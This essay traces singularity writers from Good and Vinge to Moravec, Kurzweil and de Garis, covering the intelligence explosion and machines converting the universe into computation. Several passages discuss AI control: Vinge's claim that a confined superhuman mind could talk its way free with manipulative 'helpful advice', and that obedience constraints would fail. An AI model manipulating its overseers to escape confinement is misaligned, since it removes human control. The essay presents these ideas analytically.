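# Technological singularity writers and the idea of intelligence filling the universe

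## The singularity and the idea of a universe filled with intelligence

A technological singularity is the expected point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to predict. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, introduced the term in a 1983 magazine article. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took up the subject over the following two decades. Some of these writers also predicted that the new intelligence would leave Earth and convert the matter of the universe into thinking matter. A related hypothesis, the post-biological universe, holds that most intelligence in the universe is artificial and descends from biological species that built it.

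The claim that greater-than-human machine intelligence will come within decades is separate from the claim that intelligence will spread until it fills the universe. Either could be true without the other.

A technological singularity would not necessarily lead to a universe filled with intelligence. Even if superhuman machines arrived in 2030, they might never leave Earth, might settle only a few nearby stars, or might destroy themselves and their makers within a year. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years but never claimed that it would fill the universe. A later arrival would also make little difference to how long filling the galaxy takes. Light needs roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a thousand-year delay would add at most one percent to the total. Nor would the task require superhuman intelligence,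 since machines as capable as a competent engineer could, given enough time, spread from star to star by building copies of themselves.

Kurzweil links the singularity most firmly to the idea of a universe filled with intelligence. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides the history of the universe into six stages. The singularity begins in the fifth, when human intelligence merges with its technology, and spreads from Earth to the rest of the universe in the sixth. He connects these two stages through what he calls saturation, the state in which intelligent computation uses the available matter and energy of a region. Once a civilization has saturated its own neighbourhood, he argues, it can keep growing only by expanding outward. This argument also assumes that a civilization will always want more computation, since one that decided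 it had enough could stay where it was.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers use "singularity" to mean different things. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) listed nine meanings and found three main groups: an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and accelerating change. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already separated the same three and associated them with I. J. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil respectively, among others.

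Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) started from the belief that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first such machine in the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention people need ever make. He added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge reproduces this condition,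 but Kurzweil quotes the same sentence and leaves the condition out.

The idea had precedents before 1965. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to an earlier paper by Good, from 1959, and before that to Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities quickly and to take control at some point.

The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the reasoning behind this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than anything people could have designed. Since people designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same holds for the next machine. Chalmers uses AI+ for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as the human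 is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning is meant to show that AI+ will lead to AI++. It requires that intelligence can be compared across systems, which Chalmers grants for the sake of argument, and that no disaster, ban or change of heart interrupts the series.

Another gap in the argument is the size of each improvement. A sequence of ever better machines can still slow to a halt if each improvement is smaller than the last. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction and said that a real explosion requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to ten in total, counting itself, before the process dies out, while at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone produces about 117. Good's passage gives no value for this average, which may also depend on what the machines are improving. Forethought's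 *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three cases: a runaway in software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The third is the slowest because it involves building new factories.

People often mix Good's idea with another, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and suppose the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

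2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the machines run 1,024 times as fast, and about a day and a half remains before the four-year mark. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent, as in one of Chalmers's examples, the tenth is about 2.6 times as intelligent as the machines at the start, assuming some scale on which that comparison makes sense. In theory, the process then runs through infinitely many generations before year four ends. Physical limits would stop it at some point, but Chalmers argues only that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, so there could be a lot of room for improvement first.

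Vinge, by contrast, used the word to describe a limit on predicting the future. In the 1983 article, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes, he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and said that it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. In his view, human models of the future fail once minds greater than human are steering events. He told *Wired* in a 1995 interview, catalogued by Elon University, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point." In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) made the weaker claim that what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before, and said that nothing necessarily becomes infinite.

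Kurzweil's singularity is a stretch of a smooth curve. He argues from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolution and technology progress exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Exponential growth, which multiplies by a constant factor in every period, is easy to underestimate. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake on which lily pads cover less than one percent of the surface. The owner sees no urgency and goes on holiday, but seven more doublings, a factor of 128, are enough to cover the lake. Kurzweil says technological growth will look vertical to unenhanced humans before the middle of the century, although its rate will remain finite.

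That last point separates Kurzweil's singularity from the mathematical kind, at which a quantity grows past every limit. Sandberg discusses a simple model in which knowledge X grows at the rate

X′ = gXᵠ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Start with X = 1 and g = 0.02, which is growth of 2 percent a year. With φ = 1 the growth is exponential: knowledge doubles about every 35 years and is finite in every year. With φ = 2 the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and the formula gives infinity in year 50. Hardly anyone believes in the infinity. Sandberg treats such a result as a possible warning that some factor missing from the model will take over before the date. The exponential curve contains no special year at all. Kurzweil speaks of the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable,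 but the knee moves whenever someone redraws the graph on a different scale.

One person can hold all three views in moderate form. Yudkowsky thought the moderate versions supported each other but the strong versions clashed. For example, anyone who extends today's trends to 2099, through the arrival of superhuman machines, is assuming that such machines are predictable and that they will not speed up progress beyond the trend.

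Vinge's horizon is a problem for the prediction that intelligence will fill the universe. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of the horizon with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing at its level. By that standard, nobody can say what superhuman machines will do with a galaxy. Kurzweil replies briefly that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. He has a point, since a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still safely bet that it will win. But the weak player knows the aim of the game because the rules of chess fix it, and no such rules fix the aims of machines that do not exist yet.

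### Von Neumann's remark

Histories of the subject usually begin with the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend and colleague Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. In it, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

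Ulam's remark is weak evidence for what von Neumann believed. Ulam is paraphrasing, gives no date, and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The remark appears in a passage about von Neumann's conversation and character, right after von Neumann's worry that civilization might come to value abstract science less. Ulam (1957) also told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste, though he expected to have time for changes. Later writers left out these uncertainties. Kurzweil, for example, puts the words in quotation marks as von Neumann's own.

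The remark does not mention superhuman machines either. Vinge wrote in 1993 that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". The phrase "essential singularity" may also be a mathematician's joke. In the theory of complex functions, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, which is more like losing the ability to predict than growing to infinity. Ulam does not say whether either man had that meaning in mind.

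### Computing power, distance and the search for other civilizations

Singularity writers use very large numbers in their forecasts and write them as powers of ten. For example, 10¹⁶ is a one followed by sixteen zeros, and raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. If computers double in power every two years, two forecasters who disagree a thousandfold about the power of the human brain will differ by only about twenty years on when computers match it.

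These writers measure brains, computers and the universe in calculations per second (cps). This measure counts elementary operations, regardless of what they achieve. Chalmers considered it a poor basis for predicting when machine intelligence would arrive, because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

Moore's law is Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of transistors manufacturers can cheaply fit on a chip doubles at a steady interval. Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first put the interval at one year and revised it to two in 1975. Over twenty years, doubling every year multiplies the count by about a million, and doubling every two years multiplies it by about a thousand. The law describes an industry's record, and nothing in physics guarantees that it will continue.

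As far as anyone knows, nothing travels faster than light, so in t years a civilization that starts from one planet can reach at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. As Sandberg points out, the volume of that sphere grows with the cube of time, and any exponential growth that depends on matter and energy must eventually slow to that rate. Between year 100 and year 200, the reachable volume grows eightfold, while something that doubles every two years would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Sandberg adds that knowledge or other forms of value might not be limited so directly.

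In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by the power they use. A type II civilization uses the whole output of a star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun, and a type III civilization uses the output of an entire galaxy. A civilization that saturated the solar system in Kurzweil's sense would be roughly type II.

Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) look mainly for signals or other traces of technology. The American astronomer Frank Drake began the modern radio search in 1960, when he pointed a telescope in West Virginia at two nearby stars. No search has yet produced a confirmed detection.

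That silence underlies the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The galaxy is old enough for many civilizations to have arisen long before humans did, yet astronomers see no sign of any. The prediction of a universe filled with intelligence makes the paradox harder to explain, because a civilization that converts whole galaxies should be easy to detect, and the singularity writers had to account for its absence.

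### Machine successors before 1983

The idea that machines might succeed their makers, on Earth or in space, is much older than these writers. Sandberg cites Samuel Butler's 1863 newspaper article "Darwin among the Machines", and Chalmers finds something close to the intelligence explosion in John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution". The astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan gave a chapter of *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966) to artificial intelligence and galactic civilizations. The idea mostly lacked a date, although Good had offered one for the machine. Vinge observed that science-fiction writers could once place such visions millions of years ahead, as Olaf Stapledon did in the 1930s, but now found the unknowable arriving "soon". A date matters even for the astronomers' version of the idea because it fixes the length of the biological phase, the time between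 a species' first radio technology and the dominance of its machine successors. Radio on Earth dates from the 1890s. If machines became dominant around 2030, the latest year Vinge thought likely for superhuman intelligence, the phase would last about 140 years. A civilization that survived for a million years after its first radio would then be a civilization of machines for all but about 0.014 percent of that time.

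## 1983 to 1999: Vinge's date for superhuman intelligence and Moravec's account of its spread

Vinge came to the subject through his fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", about amplified intelligence, ran in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that its ending mentions how radically such intelligence might change the world. He first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. His column in *Omni*, a popular science magazine, followed in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his first fling at the subject in print.

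Part of the column is about a practical problem for novelists. In the lines quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge says that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between for its world to remain intelligible.

The column also connects the singularity with the apparent absence of other intelligence in the universe. Vinge suggested that this absence could be explained if something drastic happens to a species at humanity's stage of development. He wrote that war or plague could be the cause, but he thought technical progress made a species' future harder to foresee than either of them did.

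Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) applies the idea to humanity. The characters own devices that stop time inside a sealed sphere. A few people inside such spheres in the twenty-third century come out to find that everyone else has vanished. Some fifty million years later, the survivors gather to start again. They argue about whether aliens killed the human race, it killed itself, or it turned into something beyond human. Vinge favors the last explanation but leaves the question open.

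Both works link the singularity to missing civilizations, but neither describes superhuman minds filling the galaxy. In the novel, those minds leave an empty Earth behind. Vinge later became less committed to the link, writing in his 1998 replies to critics that intelligence destroying itself would explain the Fermi paradox better than the singularity does. He told Blaschke that the singularity and the Fermi paradox were almost duals, one about what lies ahead in time and the other about what is out there in space.

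### The 1993 essay

In March 1993, Vinge made his full case at a symposium held by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" as one superhuman mind. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

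Vinge took the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence, but he also said that the first three depend largely on better hardware. This shared dependence weakens the argument. If four independent routes each had an even chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 94 percent. If three of them could only succeed or fail together, it would be 75 percent.

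Vinge based his forecast mainly on hardware. Computers had improved along what he called an amazingly steady curve for several decades, and he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

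Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence closely matches the range he reports for when hardware would equal the human brain. In August 1992 the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years away from the raw power of the human brain, or between 2002 and 2032. But Vinge also thought the software would take many false starts, and that self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware matched the brain only late in Moravec's range, superhuman machines would arrive after Vinge's window. For superhuman intelligence to arrive in time, either the hardware has to come early or one of the other routes has to succeed first.

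Vinge thought intelligence amplification was an easier route to superhuman intelligence because it builds on people, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems, instead of starting from nothing. He claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His proposals ranged from mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments to direct connections with the nervous system. He thought even a connection carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes precisely enough. He had hoped this route would also be safer, but he ended up unsure, because people carry the habits of a violent evolutionary past and a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

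Vinge thought governments could not prevent superhuman intelligence, even if all of them understood the danger and feared it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. This assumes that rivals can make the same advance and that nobody can enforce an agreement between them. Vinge also wrote that a machine of the kind I. J. Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, whoever builds it may gain nothing from it, and the argument then depends on the advantages of earlier machines to keep rivals building.

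Vinge did not expect confinement to work either. He compared it to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, so that ten years of your time pass in about five minutes of theirs. He had little doubt that over a period of years you could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also expected building obedience into the machine's mind to fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.

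Vinge called a human-like mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". He expected one to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years for the mind. "Strong superhumanity" would require a different kind of mind. A dog's brain running at enormous speed would probably never reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of experience, and Vinge thought people stood in a similar position relative to what might come after them. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, or grow and shrink to fit a problem. Vinge based his doubts about predicting the future on strong superhumanity, because a faster human mind would still have recognizable wants.

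Vinge also explained in the essay how his forecast could fail. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had each argued that computers cannot have minds, and Vinge accepted that if they were right, there might never be a singularity. There might also never be one if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed. A minority at the 1992 workshop thought they do, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

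Ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings. If computers doubled in power every two years, they would make up the difference in 66 years, around 2058. On the hardware trend alone, the singularity would come a few decades later if the minority view were right. Vinge thought that in that case it might never come. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and he expected the trend to level off in the early 2000s without machines that could take over the design work. The result would be a golden age of very powerful hardware, but no machine would ever wake up, and progress would end.

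### What the essay does for the cosmic idea

Vinge argued that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century. He wrote with regret that even interplanetary empires, and not just galactic ones, now seemed a subject for post-human beings. On this timeline, the machines that would form civilizations among the stars might be built by people already alive rather than by their remote descendants.

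Vinge said almost nothing about what the machines would do in space. He came closest in the essay when he wrote that people might live as long as "we can make the universe survive". There he cited the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had calculated in 1979 how life might continue forever in an expanding universe, and *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) by John Barrow and Frank Tipler. The book also discusses self-copying machines that settle the galaxy, but Vinge cited it only on immortality.

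### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec was willing to describe what would come next. He worked on robot vision, first at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1979 his Stanford Cart crossed a room full of chairs without human help, but it took about five hours because the computer had to work out the scene from camera pictures after every short move. That experience shaped how he estimated the brain's computing power. He asked how fast a computer would have to be to do the same job as a part of the brain that scientists understand fairly well, rather than counting what every neuron does.

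He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. From his own programs, Moravec reckoned that a computer needs at least a hundred instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ calculations per second

To scale up from the retina to the whole brain, Moravec noted in *Mind Children* (1988) that the brain has about a thousand times as many neurons but takes up about a hundred thousand times the volume. He multiplied by ten thousand, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, and got 10¹³ cps. By *Robot* (1999) he was using volume alone, which gives 10¹⁴ cps.

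In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. The second machine costs one ten-thousandth as much, so the forecast requires computing power per dollar to double a little over thirteen times in twenty years, or once every eighteen months. His later estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times higher, which adds only about five years at that pace.

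In *Robot*, Moravec gave dates for robots as well as chips. He expected robots to have roughly the abilities of a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040, an order that imitates evolution. Each generation would sell because it was useful, and the income would pay for the next.

The calculation's strength is that anyone can check its steps. Its main weakness is that it treats the rest of the brain as if it were retina. Nobody had written programs that matched other parts of the brain, so nobody could say whether a hundred instructions would also replace the same amount of tissue involved in planning or language. If the minority at the 1992 workshop was right about single neurons, matching the whole brain could take far more computation.

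Enough hardware would not necessarily bring intelligence either. Alexander Chislenko, one of Vinge's commentators in 1998, imagined that programmers who could already model a small insect received a million times more memory and speed over the next forty years. Without better design methods, he wrote, they would get a lot of very fast insects. Moravec's schedule partly addresses this objection because it allows four decades of work on robots that have to cope with real rooms and customers, but he assumes that design methods will keep pace with hardware.

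### From robot industry to a region of pure computation

Moravec's prediction for the universe begins with business competition. Robots take over one job after another because companies that use them can undercut those that do not, until machines run whole industries. Space suits robots better than people because they need no air and can use the sunlight and the raw materials in asteroids. Companies of robots move out beyond the reach of earthly law and begin to redesign themselves.

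In his 1998 replies, Vinge described this scenario as one where old-style humans keep the Earth while "hardball competition rules elsewhere". The programmer Finney (1997) reported in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* that Moravec expected the arrangement to be stable only for a time, with the machines in space leaving the Earth alone while their abilities matured.

In his essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1992), Moravec describes how a change in what competing robots need turns their industry into a thinking universe. At first the robots grow by occupying new territory. As the territory expands, the undeveloped frontier becomes a smaller share of it, and most competitors have no frontier left to claim. They can then grow only by making better use of the matter they already have.

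The geometry supports his claim. If the machines spread out in a sphere and are still developing only its outermost light-year, that shell makes up about 27 percent of the sphere's volume at a radius of 10 light-years, about 3 percent at 100 light-years, and 0.3 percent at 1,000.

Moravec then argues that the best use of matter is computation. A company that can test a design in simulation doesn't have to build it to discover its flaws, and if it can compute with fewer atoms, it can use the rest for more computation. He compares the process to the miniaturization that took calculators from brass wheels to microchips. Computation gradually replaces physical activity, until all the matter in the settled region is either calculating or storing something useful. The region keeps expanding at close to the speed of light, and the matter behind its edge is converted in the same way.

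*Mind Children* (1988) describes a supercivilization that spreads outward from the Sun, "converting nonlife into mind", and suggests that the process might eventually turn the entire universe into one extended thinking entity. The book appeared five years before Vinge's NASA essay and seventeen before *The Singularity Is Near*. Among writers who dated the arrival of human-level machines, Moravec was early in extending his account to the conversion of the universe.

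"One entity" may be too strong. Moravec points out that faster thought makes distances feel longer, because more subjective time passes while a signal travels. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, a radio message to the Moon would seem to take about fifteen days, and one from the Earth to the Sun almost sixteen years. Such minds would be more isolated from their neighbours than any human settlers ever were. A universe full of them might contain an enormous number of separate thinkers who share very little of their thought.

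Moravec's timetable for the robots also ends in 2040, and he gives no year for the first conversion of an asteroid or for any later stage. He expects the expansion for economic reasons, which would apply in much the same way if the robots arrived centuries later.

### Can anyone predict what superhuman machines will do?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote of "an opaque wall across the future". If he is right that we can't see past the singularity, Moravec has no basis for describing a region of space converted into computers, which would come well after it.

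The economist Robin Hanson organized a debate on Vinge's idea, which he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and in September 1998 the argument moved for two weeks to the Extropians mailing list, whose members took a strong interest in radical future technology.

Hanson rejected Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything, while humans have general language and fairly mature sciences of the mind. He saw no reason why people could not understand, in outline, how a more capable mind works, just as a group of people can manage a system too complex for any one of them.

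The philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would send out a spherical wave of colonization at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also objected that if the singularity were strictly unpredictable, nobody could foresee the effect of anything they did now, which would undermine any effort to make it go well. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that whoever passes through the singularity still has to obey the laws of physics and will not travel faster than light.

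In the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney accepted that people might be like insects beside superhuman minds, and asked what insects can predict. A butterfly has no idea what a human is, but it flies away from large animals, some of which are humans trying to catch it. Its model of people works at the level that matters to it. Finney suggested that people might predict some equally simple things about their successors, and named Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution as a candidate.

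Selection can give definite results without any knowledge of the machines' motives. Suppose a thousand groups of machines leave the Earth with equal territory, and 999 keep what they have while one doubles its territory every century. After 1,000 years, or ten doublings, that group holds just over half of all the territory. After 2,000 years it holds 99.9 percent. The doubling cannot continue forever because nothing can travel faster than light, but by the time it slows, the other groups hold a negligible share.

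This reasoning fails if there is only one group, or if the groups agree on a limit and can enforce it. Vinge had also imagined a world where it would be hard to say who was competing with whom. His 1996 essay "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", which he attached to his 1998 replies, uses bacteria as its model. Bacteria compete, but they also exchange genes across very different types, so the losers often contribute to later solutions. He thought minds in a fast network might similarly merge for a large problem and split up again for smaller ones. Selection would still favour some patterns over others, but a group that wanted to grow might not last long enough to own anything.

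Machines could spread through the universe without filling it with thought. Bostrom expected colonizing machines to arrange matter according to their values. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to make as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. His prediction of expansion would hold even if the machines turned everything they reached into park benches. Moravec's account also requires competition within the expanding region to reward computation over everything else. That is reasonable if many rivals remain after the expansion, but a single system that wins early and has no rivals left can do as it likes with the matter.

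Vinge wrote that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. The conscious part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person, with everything underneath supplying extraordinarily good intuition. Although his own intuition still favoured his stronger claim, he now argued only that technology could plausibly create superhuman intelligence within a few years, and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before.

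Under the milder version, Moravec's forecast is a legitimate guess about an unusually difficult subject. But Hanson was exasperated, because he had hoped to test a definite theory and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

Hanson had also pressed him on speed. In the 1993 essay, Vinge asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman mind appears, as if the transformation might be complete by then. Hanson objected that computers had become much faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney answered that there might still be too little computing power to make a difference, and that the effect might appear only past a certain threshold. Neither Hanson nor Finney had data that could settle the question. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate the economy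 and their total power kept growing at its present rate, the economy would double about every two years. That would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but the economy would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

### If the singularity does not happen

Vinge took the possibility of no singularity more seriously than many of his readers did. In a September 1998 post to the mailing list, he ranked the possible outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very fast takeoff first and no singularity second, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large systems in that second scenario.

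Vinge had a half-serious law for this second case, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this law, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware, so each doubling of computer power would add the same fixed amount of improvement. Even if hardware grew exponentially, software would improve only linearly. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, but he thought that if it were, people would see a series of large software projects end in disaster. If programmers instead began to get good results from methods less like engineering and more like biology, with systems whose behaviour nobody can fully specify, he would take it as a sign that the singularity was on its way.

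Vinge returned to the question in 2007 in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organization that promotes very long-term thinking. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe, and he again named software as the most likely reason for it to fail. He then described three possible futures without superhuman machines. In the first, the great powers return to nuclear confrontation and destroy most of what they have built. In the second, technology levels off and a smaller population lives well for a very long time. In the third, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers over thousands of years.

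Space settlement plays a larger part in this talk than in the 1993 essay. Vinge argued that self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth were humanity's best hope for long-term survival, because a disaster on one planet would then not wipe out the species.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of nature to make room for the interstellar civilizations that he thought a realistic writer could no longer describe. SF Encyclopedia's *Fermi Paradox* notes that the novel puts the Earth in a "Slow Zone" of the galaxy, where faster-than-light travel and genuine artificial intelligence are nearly impossible, and sets the main action farther out. In the stories he set inside that zone, human technology stops advancing after a few hundred years, and people live among the stars and remember the twentieth century as part of the "era of failed dreams".

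## 1997 to 2008: De Garis's artilects and the war over building them

Vinge thought governments could not stop superhuman machines from arriving. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born AI researcher, expected a large part of humanity to try to stop them, and billions of people to die in the resulting war. He calls the machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects", and means machines vastly more intelligent than people. He calls those who want artilects built Cosmists and those who oppose it Terrans.

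De Garis described the scenario to *Wired* in 1997, but he had worked out most of it by 1989. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he asked whether people or artilects would be the dominant species of the next century and called for a world conference on the question. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he expected military conflict between Cosmists and "Terras" on a planetary scale. He later used the title *The Artilect War* for a manuscript in 2001, a book in 2005 and a conference paper in 2008.

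### A builder of artificial brains

De Garis was trying to build the artilects he warned about. For his doctorate in Brussels he used genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection in software. He generated random strings of bits, each setting the connection strengths in a network of at most 16 artificial neurons. Each network moved a set of stick legs on a screen. De Garis kept the strings whose legs walked farthest, copied them with small random changes, and repeated this until the legs walked well.

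In 1993, at a laboratory in Kyoto, de Garis began announcing that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. In the manuscript of *The Artilect War* (2001), he reported that the engineer Michael Korkin had built him a special computer that could evolve a module of about a thousand neurons in a few seconds and store 64,000 modules, or 75 million neurons by his count. He pointed out that this was only one order of magnitude short of his goal. But 75 million was the machine's capacity, and he did not yet have a brain to put in it. His team was still evolving modules one at a time, and some failed to evolve. In *An Artificial Brain* (2001), he and Korkin planned for the finished brain to control a robot kitten.

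Much of the difficulty was the human labour. At five seconds a module, the machine could evolve all 64,000 in under four days. But people had to decide what each module should do and how to score it, and then connect the modules by hand. One engineer specifying ten modules every working day would need about 25 years. De Garis called the work a "black art", with no theory to guide it. At Xiamen University in 2008 he started a four-year project with a smaller target of 15,000 modules. Danaylov (2012) reports in *Hugo de Garis on AI* that de Garis retired in 2010.

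### From atoms to artilects

De Garis's estimate of what an artilect could do begins with the human brain. In the conference paper, *The Artilect War* (2008), he multiplies three round numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 10 signals a second = 10¹⁶ bit operations a second

This is a hundred times Moravec's later figure for the brain, but a factor of a hundred hardly matters next to the numbers that follow. De Garis expected Moore's law to lead to devices that store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. An object that fits in the hand has about 10²⁴ atoms, and he assumed that an atom could switch between its two states in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds:

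10²⁴ atoms × 10¹⁵ switches a second = 10³⁹ bit operations a second

De Garis gives the result as roughly 10⁴⁰, which is ten times too high for 10²⁴ atoms. The difference doesn't matter, because that many carbon atoms weigh only about 20 grams. An apple, his favourite example of a hand-sized object, has more than 10²⁵ atoms, enough to reach 10⁴⁰. He gives 10⁵² for an asteroid-sized artilect, which would take 10³⁷ atoms, or a rock about 600 metres across. On these figures, the hand-held device would outperform the brain by a factor of 10²⁴, and the asteroid-sized one would outperform the brain by a factor of 10³⁶.

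Moore's law alone would not produce such a device, because it describes flat chips. A cube of 10²⁴ atoms has only 10¹⁶ on each face, so using the whole volume multiplies the number by a hundred million. De Garis relied on molecular-scale engineering for the move to three dimensions, and on an "artificial embryology" that would grow machines the way an embryo grows.

Heat is also a problem. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a device that erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, well over a hundred times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. De Garis knew that such circuits would explode, so he specified reversible computing, which avoids this loss by never erasing information. He believed it would generate no heat. In the usual reversible designs, however, the heat falls only as the switching slows down, and his device has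 to switch in a quadrillionth of a second.

Even if engineers solved all of this, they would have a machine that flips bits very fast, which De Garis concedes is not the same as intelligence. He wrote in 2008 that the best supercomputers were already close to 10¹⁶ operations a second and still far from intelligent by human standards. If somebody knew how to run a human mind on 10¹⁶ operations a second, the hand-held device could run 10²⁴ such minds at once, or perhaps one mind so fast that it lived through 3 × 10¹⁶ years in a second. Neither would be a mind a trillion trillion times more intelligent than a person, if such a comparison means anything. Vinge had made the same point with his example of a dog's mind running at high speed.

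De Garis expected future neuroscience to show how to build intelligent machines. Molecule-sized robots would explore the living brain and reveal how its circuits produce intelligence. Researchers would then develop an "intelligence theory" that explains why Einstein was more intelligent than most people and how to build something even more intelligent. He answered critics such as Penrose by arguing that nature assembles an intelligent, conscious being from molecules every time a baby develops, so science can eventually learn to do it too.

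The baby is good evidence that matter can be arranged into a human-level mind, but it provides no evidence that anything can be 10²⁴ times better, or about when artilects might be built. De Garis himself did not expect true artilects within the thirty or forty years he thought he had left.

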